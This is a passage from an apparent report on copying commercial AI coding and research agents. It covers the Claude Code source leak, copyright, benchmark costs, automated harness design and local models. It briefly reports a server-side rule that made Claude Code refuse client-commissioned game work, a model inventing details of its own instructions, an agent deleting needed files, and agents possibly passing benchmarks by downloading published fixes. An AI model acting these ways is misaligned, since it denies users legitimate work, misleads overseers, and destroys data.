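The hardest part to copy is a model trained for the product, like OpenAI's version of o3 or the Qwen models inside Manus. Copying it requires training a replacement, which several groups have done for web research. WebShaper-32B, trained from an open-weight Qwen model, scored 53.3% on GAIA, nearly as high as Hugging Face's copy with o1. Alibaba later released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model for the same kind of work. Its developers say it is faster and cheaper than comparable agents, according to McConnon's *Deep research on a dime*.

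Until open-weight models improved, copying the harness did little to reduce people's dependence on the large AI companies. OpenDevin, Hugging Face's agent and JoyAgent all got their best results with closed models. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) still listed the cost of commercial services among the main problems of open research agents.

Those services include more than the model. JoyAgent's GAIA score fell from 75.2% to 58.8% when its developers replaced Google search results with Bing's. This 16-point drop is larger than the original gap between Deep Research and Hugging Face's copy. A company that already has good search access and secure machines for running tasks has an advantage that doesn't appear in the harness's code.

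Reliability also takes time to build. Su and colleagues found that research agents' results varied from run to run because models ignored the required answer format, searches returned different pages, connections dropped, and models misunderstood error messages. Their harness fixes the answer format, retries failed calls, and switches to a backup tool when retries don't help. Demonstration videos usually show a run that went well, so viewers don't see these problems. Pass rates don't fully capture them either. Raad argues in Baseten's *Building AI agents, open code, and open source* that benchmarks often mislead users about a product's quality.

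A company can also pay people to keep fixing such problems. Manus had 105 employees by December 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, while OpenManus listed five makers.

### The projects in late 2026

A maintained copy is more useful to a low-resource actor than one that appeared quickly, because an abandoned harness stops working as models, interfaces and tool formats change. In October 2026, Opper added a note to its post saying that Delvin's code no longer runs as shown because it relied on an older version of Opper's software.

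Development of OpenManus seems to have slowed or stopped. Star History's *FoundationAgents/OpenManus* (2026) counted no code updates in the week to November 21, 2026, and an earlier snapshot, GitStar's *FoundationAgents/OpenManus*, dates the latest change to February 11, 2026. The project had 32,835 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 13, 2025, according to Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2025), and 59,000 by November 2026. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so these figures measure attention rather than use.

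OpenHands and OpenCode are still under active development. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) counted about 8,300 recorded code changes for OpenHands and 16,000 for OpenCode in September. OpenCode also had more stars than Claude Code, 208,000 to 142,000, though that doesn't mean it has more users.

Neubig, Brennan and Wang founded a company to develop OpenHands, which now offers a toolkit for building other agents and a paid hosted version alongside the free program. OpenCode had reached version 2.0.29 when Grootendorst examined it in November 2026, and it uses a shared server that different interfaces can connect to. Someone who wants an open harness can now start with either one instead of copying a commercial agent.

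## Leaked prompts and source code

Leaks take some of the guesswork out of re-creating a commercial agent. Prompts from commercial agents circulate widely, and on March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's client, the part that runs on the user's machine. The code showed exactly how Claude Code manages context, permissions and sub-agents. But rivals had already published harnesses with many of the same features, and the Claude model stayed on Anthropic's servers.

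### What each kind of material reveals

A system prompt shows how a company wants its model to behave and often hints at what has gone wrong before. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the prompts and code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering* (2026). Six had prompts warning the model not to do more than the user had asked. None specified which harmful requests the model should refuse. Those refusals depend on the model's training and any checks on the provider's servers, so copying a prompt doesn't copy those safeguards.

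Tool descriptions reveal what an agent can do, but they can be wrong about how a tool works. OpenCode's developers wrote in the description of their editing tool that an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code.

Client code shows what the harness does, including when it shortens the history, which commands need approval and how it recovers from errors. It usually also contains the tool descriptions and much of the prompt, but some instructions may come from a server. Codex, for example, downloads a separate prompt for each model from OpenAI. Codex's public code still includes prompt templates that the program no longer uses, so someone reading the official source could copy the wrong text.

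Claude Code can also receive instructions this way. In late October 2026, users reported a new rule against recreating specific existing video games, according to VPNLab.io's *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (2026). The rule came from Anthropic's servers, so nobody could have found it in the code that leaked in March. The user who publicised it said there was no way to turn it off. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rule by October 30. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reported complaints that it also blocked work that clients had commissioned.

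### Collections of commercial prompts

Volunteers collect commercial products' prompts on GitHub. One of the best-known collections, system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools, has files for Cursor, Devin, Manus and many other products. According to galratner's *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain*, another group, CCLeaks, had spent months making Claude Code's scrambled code readable before the leak.

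Collected prompts are often hard to authenticate. Models can invent convincing details about their own instructions, as gpt-oss-20b did when Mavrin asked about its tools. An uploader may also have combined several versions or attached the wrong product name. Text from a harness's code is better evidence than text from a model's replies. Some companies publish prompts themselves, as Anthropic has done for its Claude chat apps since 2024, so readers can compare collected copies with the published versions.

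Even an authentic prompt may not be the one that customers get. The leaked Claude Code source limits the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its closing summary, but Barbaste and colleagues found that these limits applied only to Anthropic's internal builds. Customers' versions included an instruction to be brief, without word limits. Mistral tests different prompts on different users of its harness, Vibe, so two people could obtain different prompts that are both authentic.

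Prompts also go out of date. In April 2026, every prompt in the study that mentioned the version-control program git told the model not to save changes to the project's history without permission. By July, Mistral had replaced this rule with instructions for saving changes, and OpenAI had dropped it from Codex's newest prompts.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic's developers write Claude Code in TypeScript, and a build tool called Bun turns it into compact JavaScript that is hard to read. Bun can also produce source maps, which are debugging files that link the compact code to the original and can be used to recover it. According to Trend Micro, Bun does this by default, and nobody had added source maps to the list of files to leave out of the release. As a result, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public site for distributing software, with a 59.8-megabyte source map.

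Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time on March 31 (VentureBeat, 2026). The map exposed about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Within hours, other people had copied the code to many GitHub repositories (online project folders).

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quoted a spokesperson who called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The spokesperson said no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed. The leak didn't include Claude's weights. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February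 2025.

Anthropic withdrew the package and used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright holders ask websites to remove infringing copies. Late on March 31, GitHub received a notice from Anthropic naming one repository and nearly 100 of its forks (linked copies). GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Since 2014, its policy has been to leave forks online unless a notice explicitly includes them (*A Better DMCA Process*, 2014). But Anthropic also alleged in this notice that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original, which GitHub gave as its reason for disabling the whole network, according to Ars Technica.

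Many of the 8,100 repositories were legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which doesn't contain the client's source. One belonged to a developer known as Theo, who had only edited a skill file, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the 96 forks listed in the notice, and GitHub restored the others. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the wider takedown was "not intentional", and Thariq Shihipar, also of Anthropic, blamed a communication mistake, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. The 8,100 figure refers to the repositories GitHub disabled, though some reports, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, described it as more than 8,100 takedown requests.

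The takedowns couldn't remove every copy because people had also stored the code on decentralised services that don't respond to such notices, according to wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*. The post also describes how Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, rewrote the core of Claude Code before Anthropic's lawyers acted. The project, claw-code, now has versions in Python and Rust. It gained about 100,000 GitHub stars within days, and Barbaste and colleagues still listed it as an open-source project in July.

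### What readers learned from the code

Barbaste and colleagues used a copy of the leaked source for their account of Claude Code. They warn that this is the hardest part of their study to reproduce, because the copy was never an official release and the product has changed since.

Claude Code summarises the conversation when its estimated length comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable context limit. It first replaces images with short markers, then has the model write the summary, and then reloads up to five files so that the agent can continue working. The opening prompt describes only a core set of the harness's 43 tools, which makes the prompt about 40% shorter, and the model searches for the other tools when it needs them.

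Much of the design reduces cost. For example, a marker divides the system prompt into a fixed part and a part that can change. Anthropic's servers can then reuse their processing of the fixed part, even between sessions.

The agent keeps its long-term memory in folders of plain-text notes for each project. Users and organisations can add standing instructions in files named `CLAUDE.md`. The agent finds code by searching for keywords and opening files as needed. It doesn't use embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that a program can search by meaning.

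The permission system has three layers. Fixed rules and hooks come first. A hook is a small program that the user attaches to an event, such as a tool call, and that can block it. Next, a model assesses the action, and if the matter is still unresolved, the harness asks the user. Background sub-agents can't ask the user, so the harness denies any of their requests that would need an answer.

A sub-agent can start with a copy of its parent's context and its own record of the files it has read, so the two don't interfere with each other. Its system prompt is identical to its parent's, which lets the servers reuse earlier processing. In a mode for larger jobs, a lead agent directs workers through research, synthesis, implementation and verification. The workers can use only 16 tools.

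Claude Code had no automatic way to detect that an agent was stuck repeating itself, a common feature that Gemini CLI and OpenHands both had.

The code also revealed some of Anthropic's plans. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) describes a mode called KAIROS, which runs the agent in the background, and defences against distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the leak included unreleased features and internal data on model performance.

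### Did the leak give away an advantage?

OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published the code of their own harnesses before the leak, which is an argument against VentureBeat's description of it as a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". In April 2026, Codex had about 621,000 lines of code and Gemini CLI 568,000, both more than the leaked client. Codex also had stronger built-in protection against harmful commands because it used the operating system to restrict what they could do, which Claude Code offered only as an option.

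The basic designs were similar too. All eleven harnesses in the study use some version of ReAct's loop of acting and observing. Seven, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, have a model summarise the history when the history nears a set length. None uses embeddings to search code, and none runs its agent on a general-purpose toolkit such as LangChain. Before the leak, someone could have learned most of how to build a commercial-grade harness from Codex.

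Claude Code had some distinctive features in April, when Barbaste and colleagues first examined eight of the harnesses. They identified it as the only one that loaded tool descriptions on demand and the only one that had a model review actions needing approval, and it stood out for its user-written hooks. When they examined the harnesses again in July, Codex had all three features.

The timing would fit copying from the leak, but other explanations exist. Codex's hooks have almost the same names as Claude Code's, but Anthropic's users need those names to write hooks, so OpenAI didn't need leaked code to find them. Codex also searches its tools with a different method from Claude Code's, and Barbaste and colleagues describe the two search systems as independent work. Some of the other apparent spread comes from a change in the sample. The study says that on-demand loading went from one harness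 to three, but the third, Hermes, wasn't in the April edition.

Even with the source code, it can be hard to tell copying from independent invention. Barbaste and colleagues say in one place that OpenHands arrived independently at a prompt divided into fixed and changing parts, and in another that it adopted the idea from Claude Code. Some developers credit their sources in code comments. The comments in Hermes, for example, credit OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw and Goose, all open-source projects. This shows that developers borrow from open code, but it is little evidence of whether they also used the leaked code, since a developer who had would have good reason not to mention it.

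It is unclear whether any open project solved more tasks because of the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared code but ran no benchmarks, and claw-code's stars show only that people were interested. A proper test would compare versions of one harness with and without a leaked feature, using the same model. Open projects probably had little to gain on short programming tasks, since Liu and Han found that Claude Code did no better than OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent on their hardest tasks, even with a Claude model.

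*Agentic Harness Engineering*, an experiment cited by Barbaste and colleagues, suggests which parts of a harness would be most worth copying. It started with an agent that had only a command line, and software then improved the harness automatically. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3 and middleware (code that runs between steps of the loop) by 2.2. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points. These weren't Claude Code's components, but the result gives reason to doubt that copying only a leaked prompt would help much.

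Rivals probably gained more from seeing Anthropic's plans and its methods for cutting costs. They also saved time on reverse engineering, though the February 2025 leak and CCLeaks had already revealed part of the design. The information soon became outdated, as Claude Code had gone from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.206 by July.

Companies still see some value in keeping harness code private. In May 2026, Google announced that it would replace Gemini CLI with the closed-source Antigravity CLI. It ended Gemini CLI's consumer service in June, but the code it had already published remains available under a licence that lets others copy and modify it. Rivals can keep using the old design, but they won't see Google's later improvements.

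### Copyright and rewriting code with an AI model

US copyright law protects the way a program expresses its ideas, but not the ideas, methods or systems themselves. So anyone may write a harness that summarises its history 13,000 tokens before its context limit. Copying Anthropic's code for doing this, or long passages of its prompts, is much riskier. Translating the code into another programming language doesn't remove the risk, because a translation can also infringe copyright.

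Programmers who want to reproduce a program without infringing its copyright often use a clean-room process. One group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 US appeals court decision, shows why this can help. About 30% of an Altai program was code that one of its programmers had copied from a former employer. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the program without access to the copied code. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the court ruled that the rewritten one didn't infringe.

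Claw-code's developers also call it a clean-room rewrite, but the term is doubtful if the person directing the work had read the leaked source. A rewrite of this size in a few hours almost certainly relied on an AI coding agent, and giving an agent the original code and asking for a Python version would amount to translation. But a rewrite doesn't infringe just because its author saw the original. A court would set aside the unprotected ideas and the parts that any efficient program would need, then compare what was left. Claw-code might keep only Claude Code's general structure or follow the original closely.

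AI agents could also carry out something closer to a clean-room process. One agent would read the original code and write a specification, and a second would write new code from the specification alone. The developer could save both agents' prompts as evidence of what each had seen. But the second agent's model might have learned the original code in training, particularly if its training data included copies from GitHub. Whether courts would accept such a process is unsettled.

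Anthropic also may not own the copyright to all of Claude Code. Claude Code had written all recent contributions to its own code, according to TBPN Digest's *Claude Code source code leaked to NPM via accidentally published map file* (2026). A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office said the same year that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of an AI model's output, though a person can own what they add by selecting, arranging or editing it.

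Claude Code may still have copyright protection. *Thaler* concerned an image with a machine named as its sole author, while people have directed and edited Claude Code and presumably wrote parts of it. A court would have to decide which parts had enough human contribution to qualify. The takedowns don't settle this, because GitHub can act on a DMCA notice without a court ruling on who owns the code. The human authorship requirement could also weaken the copyright in claw-code if an AI agent wrote most of it.

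Besides copyright, Anthropic could argue that the code contained trade secrets, although it would have to account for having published them itself. Other countries' laws also differ. A low-resource actor can start from an open-source harness whose licence permits changes, as Alibaba did with Qwen Code, and avoid these questions.

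## What it costs to build and run a competitive harness

A small group can start from an open-source harness for free, but it still has to pay for engineering, evaluation, model use and upkeep. Engineering means writing or adapting the harness, and evaluation means running it on test tasks to see whether a change helped. For model use, the group pays a provider per token or pays for hardware by the hour. Upkeep means keeping everything running as models and interfaces change. For short programming tasks, an open-weight model can cost as little as 10 cents per attempt, and checking the result may cost far more than producing it.

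### Cost per solved task

The usual way to compare agents by price is:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ pass rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this measure, which it defines as the expected cost of one correct solution. If an attempt costs 10 cents and half of all attempts succeed, each solved task costs 20 cents on average, because the user also pays for one failed attempt per success. On a benchmark with one attempt per task, the measure equals total spending divided by the number of tasks solved.

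The resulting price doesn't apply to every task. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass rate of 50%, but retrying the tasks it fails only wastes money. If the pass rate is zero, the formula gives no answer. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a smaller version of the benchmark, lists a run of OpenAI's o3 that cost $585.71 and solved no tasks.

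A poor agent can also have a low cost per solved task. On Red Hat's leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b in Claude Code has one of the two lowest costs, 3 cents, but it fails 62% of the tasks.

The formula also omits the cost of human checking. A benchmark has hidden tests that identify failures, but a user usually has to check every attempt. If an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *r* and the pass rate is *p*, each correct solution costs (*c* + *r*) ÷ *p*. This assumes that the user catches every mistake. A mistake that nobody notices until later can cost much more.

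### Red Hat's test on 500 tasks

*Coding Agent Bench* is a public repository of test code and results from the software company Red Hat. Red Hat ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in five harnesses, including Pi, a small open-source harness. The company also ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Each agent had one attempt per task.

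| Model and harness | Pass rate | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Pi | 65.0% | 325 | $51 | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode | 54.8% | 274 | $67 | $0.13 | $0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 86.8% | 434 | $395 | $0.79 | $0.91 |

Red Hat calculated the cost of each Qwen run by charging $4 an hour for each A100, an NVIDIA data-centre graphics card. An earlier version of the results, *Coding Agent Leaderboard*, gives run times of 6 hours 26 minutes for Pi and 8 hours 19 minutes for OpenCode. Both costs work out at $8 an hour, so Red Hat evidently charged for two cards. The costs exclude idle time between runs and the labour of setting up the cards.

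It also makes the cost depend on how many tasks run at once. In October 2026, Red Hat's leaderboard showed the same pass rates but different costs for Qwen, at 12 cents per solved task in Pi and 11 cents in OpenCode. The average attempt took 437 seconds in Pi and 370 in OpenCode, although OpenCode's full run had taken longer. Fewer OpenCode attempts may have run in parallel, or a few slow ones may have delayed the finish. The original gap between 16 and 24 cents therefore isn't good evidence that Pi is cheaper. The difference between the models is more reliable, because Opus still cost 91 cents, roughly six to eight times as much as Qwen in Pi.

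Human checking can reverse that ranking. Suppose a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt. Using Red Hat's original costs, a correct solution then costs $7.85 with Qwen in Pi and $6.67 with Opus, because Opus produces fewer failures to check. Opus is cheaper when checking takes more than about two minutes per attempt. A low-resource actor who can test results automatically, or who doesn't mind some failures, benefits much more from a cheap model.

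On the October leaderboard, Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open-weight model, solved 94.0% of the tasks in OpenCode at 6 cents per solved task, but only 63.2% in Pi. In Liu and Han's larger test, by contrast, OpenCode did worse with this model than the other two harnesses did. If Red Hat's agents had internet access, they may have solved some of the 94% by downloading published fixes, as agents did in Liu and Han's first runs.

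Harder tasks cost more. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from a Belgian research centre, tested Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, using rented graphics cards. Qwen3.8-27B solved 28 to 33 of them at about 30 to 36 cents each. GLM-5.3-Flash needed four cards instead of one and solved 32 or 33 tasks, at about 69 cents each in Codex and $1.41 in Claude Code or Pi. (imec's summary gives roughly half these amounts for GLM because it divides by the number of tasks attempted.)

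imec's figures for Pi exclude runs in which one or two agents got stuck repeating themselves until a four-hour limit stopped them. Such a failure is expensive on rented hardware because the cards keep running for everyone else's finished work. At imec's rental price, one stuck agent would raise the cost of a GLM run from $45 to at least $73.

### Small and large harnesses

The core agent in mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, plus some code for connecting to the model and running commands. Claude Code and Codex each have more than half a million lines. Much of the extra code handles permissions, long-term memory and saved sessions.

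A company needs much of that code because its customers run the agent on their own computers, which hold files they must not lose. A small group that runs each task in a disposable software environment can omit most of the permission system and the interface. It still needs a time limit and a way to stop loops, as imec's runs show.

The extra code doesn't reliably raise pass rates. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It solved 29.8% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 27.5% in Claude Code, 13.9% in OpenHands and 35.5% in Goose. With the stronger Opus 4.6, scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in ForgeCode, so a well-designed harness may still raise scores considerably on this benchmark. But settings may differ between leaderboard entries, and Lee and colleagues couldn't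 reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code.

Larger harnesses usually have longer prompts, which the user pays for at every step. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions in Claude Code, 11,400 in Codex, and 240 in a basic harness with only a command line.

Studies disagree on how much the choice of harness affects cost. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) describes a study from the University of California, Berkeley, that compared harnesses across seven models. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much per attempt as the cheapest. Running GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code. The study found no statistically significant difference in quality in any of its 42 comparisons, but with samples of 30 tasks it could easily have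 missed a modest one. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found a much larger cost gap, in which Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much as Pi on 24 coding tasks.

Caching may explain part of the disagreement. Providers charge less for prompt text that their servers have recently processed, so a long prompt that never changes can be fairly cheap. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports that Claude Code got almost none of its input from the cache in tests where other harnesses got 56% to 85%. The cause was the whole connection between harness and provider, including a gateway that passed on the requests. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* also used a gateway to run open-weight models in Claude Code, so the gap it found may partly reflect a connection that cached poorly. A user choosing a harness on cost should check how researchers counted repeated input, both in these papers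 and in the 40-fold token difference that Vats and Golev reported.

### Who builds harnesses and what testing costs

Zaninotto's audit for the software company Marmelab covered 246 open-source repositories that contain harnesses or are presented as harnesses, along with 57 publications about them. Only ten of the 28 repositories with the most stars are complete agents. Most of the others are collections of skills or add-ons for existing agents. Half were less than a year old in September 2026.

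Harness builders include OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and many individuals. Individuals can publish popular harness software. For example, ponytail, a three-month-old collection under one person's account, had nearly as many stars as Claude Code after only 224 code changes. Barbaste and colleagues counted more than two dozen actively maintained coding harnesses besides the eleven they studied. Several of those came from Chinese developers of open-weight models.

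Few of these builders measure what their work achieves. Zaninotto cites a test of one model in eight harnesses, in which pass rates ranged from 68% to 88%. The test had only 25 tasks, so the best and worst harnesses differed by five tasks, and chance could account for much of that. Zaninotto overstates the case in calling the test "about the only thing anyone has properly measured", since the Berkeley study had already appeared.

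Cost is one reason for the lack of measurement. At Red Hat's original prices, a single pass through SWE-bench Verified costs $51 with Qwen in Pi and $395 with Opus in Claude Code. The nine or so passes needed to detect a 2-point improvement would cost roughly $460 with Qwen and $3,600 with Opus, and the 36 needed for a 1-point improvement would cost roughly $1,850 and $14,200. Commercial developers can pay this for every important change, but individuals usually can't.

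Smaller test sets reduce the cost of testing a harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) selected 80 of its 350 tasks, which together cost about a quarter as much to run as the full set. The average pass rate was 66.1% on both sets, but the researchers used those same results to choose the 80 tasks, which makes the match closer than it would otherwise be. A set this size is useful for checking whether an update has broken something, but too small to confirm a gain of one or two points.

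Using a harness without testing it at all is risky with small models. *Pairing Matters* (2026) ran 18 combinations of harness and lightweight model on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the harness changed one model's pass rate by as much as 44 points, and the best harness for one model wasn't always the best for another. A 100-task test can easily detect a loss that large, and at 10 cents per attempt it costs $10 per combination.

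### Automated harness design

A group can also have a model design the harness. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, or ADAS, describe such a search in terms of three choices: which designs are possible, how to look for better ones, and how to score them. In their version, a design can be any Python program built on a framework of under 100 lines. The search then works as follows:

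1. GPT-4 reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, and describes a new idea.
2. It writes the code and reviews it twice.
3. The program attempts a set of validation questions using a cheaper model, GPT-3.5. If it crashes, GPT-4 can try to repair it up to five times.
4. The program and its score go into the archive, and the next round begins.

After 30 rounds, the best design for maths questions in several languages scored 53.4% on separate test questions, compared with 39.0% for the best human design Hu and colleagues tried. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 3 points and within the margin of error. They suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary knowledge, which a better harness can't supply. All the tasks were questions with a single answer, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work through many steps.

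Their search doesn't need expensive hardware, but it may still not pay for itself. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared the cost per correct answer of designs found this way with that of the human designs the search started from. Suppose the search costs *F*, the old design costs *c*₀ per attempt with pass rate *p*₀, and the new design costs *c*₁ with pass rate *p*₁. The new design becomes the cheaper way to get correct answers after this many attempts:

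*n* = *F* ÷ (*c*₀ × *p*₁/*p*₀ − *c*₁)

If the part in brackets is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself, because the new design costs too much to run for the improvement it brings. El and colleagues found this on two of their four datasets. On the other two, the search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions. They also found that the search worked better when the model ignored its own earlier designs, which suggests that it learned little from them.

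A cheap model makes it harder to recover the cost of a harness search. If a $1,000 search raised Qwen's pass rate in Pi from 65% to 70% without changing the cost per attempt, a group would need about 126,000 attempts to break even. It might still want the new harness, which could solve tasks that the old one would fail on every attempt.

Meta-Harness, a more recent method by Lee and colleagues, gives the designing model much more information. The designer, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, can open the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier candidate, so it can look for the cause of a failure. After a quick check that a new candidate runs, separate software scores it on a "search set" of tasks. A typical search tries about 60 candidates over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In a text classification test, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the designer could read the logs and 34.6%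 when it saw only the code and scores.

The search on Terminal-Bench 2.0 began with an open harness, Terminus-KIRA, and the first six candidates all made it worse. After the first two failed, the designer noticed that both had added an instruction to clean up, which led the agent to delete files it still needed. The seventh candidate kept the existing loop but ran one command before the agent started and added a list of the machine's files, programming languages and other software to the prompt, so the agent didn't have to look for them. This took about 80 lines of code.

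With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. This is weak evidence of a real improvement, because the difference is one or two tasks and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. Their text classification result is stronger because they kept the test questions separate. A harness for gpt-oss-120b reached 48.6% on those questions, compared with 40.9% for the best human design. So an automated search can help an open-weight model, at least on a narrow task with clear answers.

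Lee and colleagues give no price for a search, but Red Hat's figures allow a rough estimate. Testing 60 candidates on 50 tasks each takes 3,000 attempts. At the original cost per attempt, this would cost about $310 with Qwen in Pi or $2,400 with Opus in Claude Code. The designing model costs extra, and its input may be long, since one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs. Some searches are smaller. *HERO* (2026) reused Meta-Harness for writing programs and database queries and needed only 4 to 11 rounds of three candidates.

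A small model can design a harness in place of a leading closed model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to edit its own harness, and it did about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification. This avoids the cost of using a closed model but adds the cost of training the small one.

Before most of these tools existed, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, prompts and harnesses. It estimated that most were worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute. Any further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and harnesses needed none. The paper warned that many more people could therefore extend what leading models can do. But two of the harness methods made the model 80 to 100 times as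 expensive to run, and the paper didn't estimate the cost of human labour.

### The costs that still keep small groups out

Cost no longer keeps many people from building and running a harness for short programming tasks. The code is free, a useful test costs tens of dollars, and an automated search may cost a few hundred. A group would pay much more to run the strongest open-weight models on its own hardware, but it can rent them by the token or the hour.

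Upkeep is harder to avoid. Pi has a small core, but its developers recorded about 6,400 code changes in its first 13 months, according to Zaninotto. Even organisations that only test models have to maintain their harnesses, and Epoch AI had to upgrade its own substantially in February 2026. A group that uses a maintained open harness leaves most of this work to the harness's developers, but it still has to test their updates. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found with Qwen Code that a new version can cost more to run without solving more tasks.

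Small groups are at the greatest disadvantage when they need to improve on widely available harnesses. They can afford enough runs to find large faults, but not the repeated runs needed to confirm many small gains. They also need test tasks that resemble their own work and a reliable way to score them. Programmers often have automated tests for scoring. In fields where only an expert can tell whether the agent succeeded, the expert's time may cost more than the model and the harness together.

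## Agents on consumer hardware

A small group that rents a model by the token or the hour depends on a company that can close its account. Running the agent on the group's own machine removes that dependence. Several models from 2026 that run on one gaming graphics card or a well-equipped desktop can fix bugs, run commands and operate other software. But they are usually slower than hosted models and need more supervision.

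### Fitting a model into memory

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores them with fewer bits. For example, a group of four weights might be 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, and stores one scale for the group, here 0.10. The weights become 7, −3, 1 and 0, and multiplying by the scale gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. With 8 bits the steps are about 18 times finer, so the errors are very small. With 2 bits and a scale of 0.70, the last three weights would all become 0. Practical methods reduce these errors by choosing the scales carefully.

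The memory needed for the weights is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model in Red Hat's tests, needs 70 GB at 16 bits per weight and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. The version Raschka recommends in *Using Local Coding Agents* is a download of about 22 GB, probably because it keeps some weights at higher precision and also stores the quantization scales.

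The machine also needs room for the context. As a model reads, its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, store numbers known as keys and values so that the model needn't process the same text again for every new token. Each layer has one or more sets of these, known as heads. The space per token is:

bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

According to Qwen's published description, Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, stores the full context in only 16 of its 64 layers. For each token, each of these layers stores a key and a value of 256 numbers for each of four heads. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 65,536 bytes per token, or 8.6 GB for a context of 131,072 tokens. The 4-bit weights take another 13.5 GB. If all 64 layers stored the full context this way, the context alone would take 34 GB.

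Meta went further with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents on personal machines. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that only every fourth layer attends to the whole context, while the others attend to the last 2,048 tokens. With two heads of 128 numbers per layer, the same 131,072 tokens take only about 1.8 GB of memory.

A model can therefore fit on a graphics card and still be unusable as an agent. OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB, but Mavrin argues that this is too little for coding, which needs contexts of 128,000 tokens or more. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report, treats 32 GB as the practical ceiling for consumer graphics cards. Some newer desktops and laptops have far more memory, which the processor and graphics chip share. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, notes that the best versions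 have 128 GB. That still isn't enough for the largest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, whose 753 billion parameters would need about 377 GB at 4 bits each.

### Why some large models run fast

To generate each token, the machine has to read the weights involved from memory, and this often limits its speed. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, so at 4 bits per parameter the machine reads about 1.5 GB. For a dense 27-billion-parameter model, it reads 13.5 GB, nine times as much. All 35 billion parameters of the Qwen model still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

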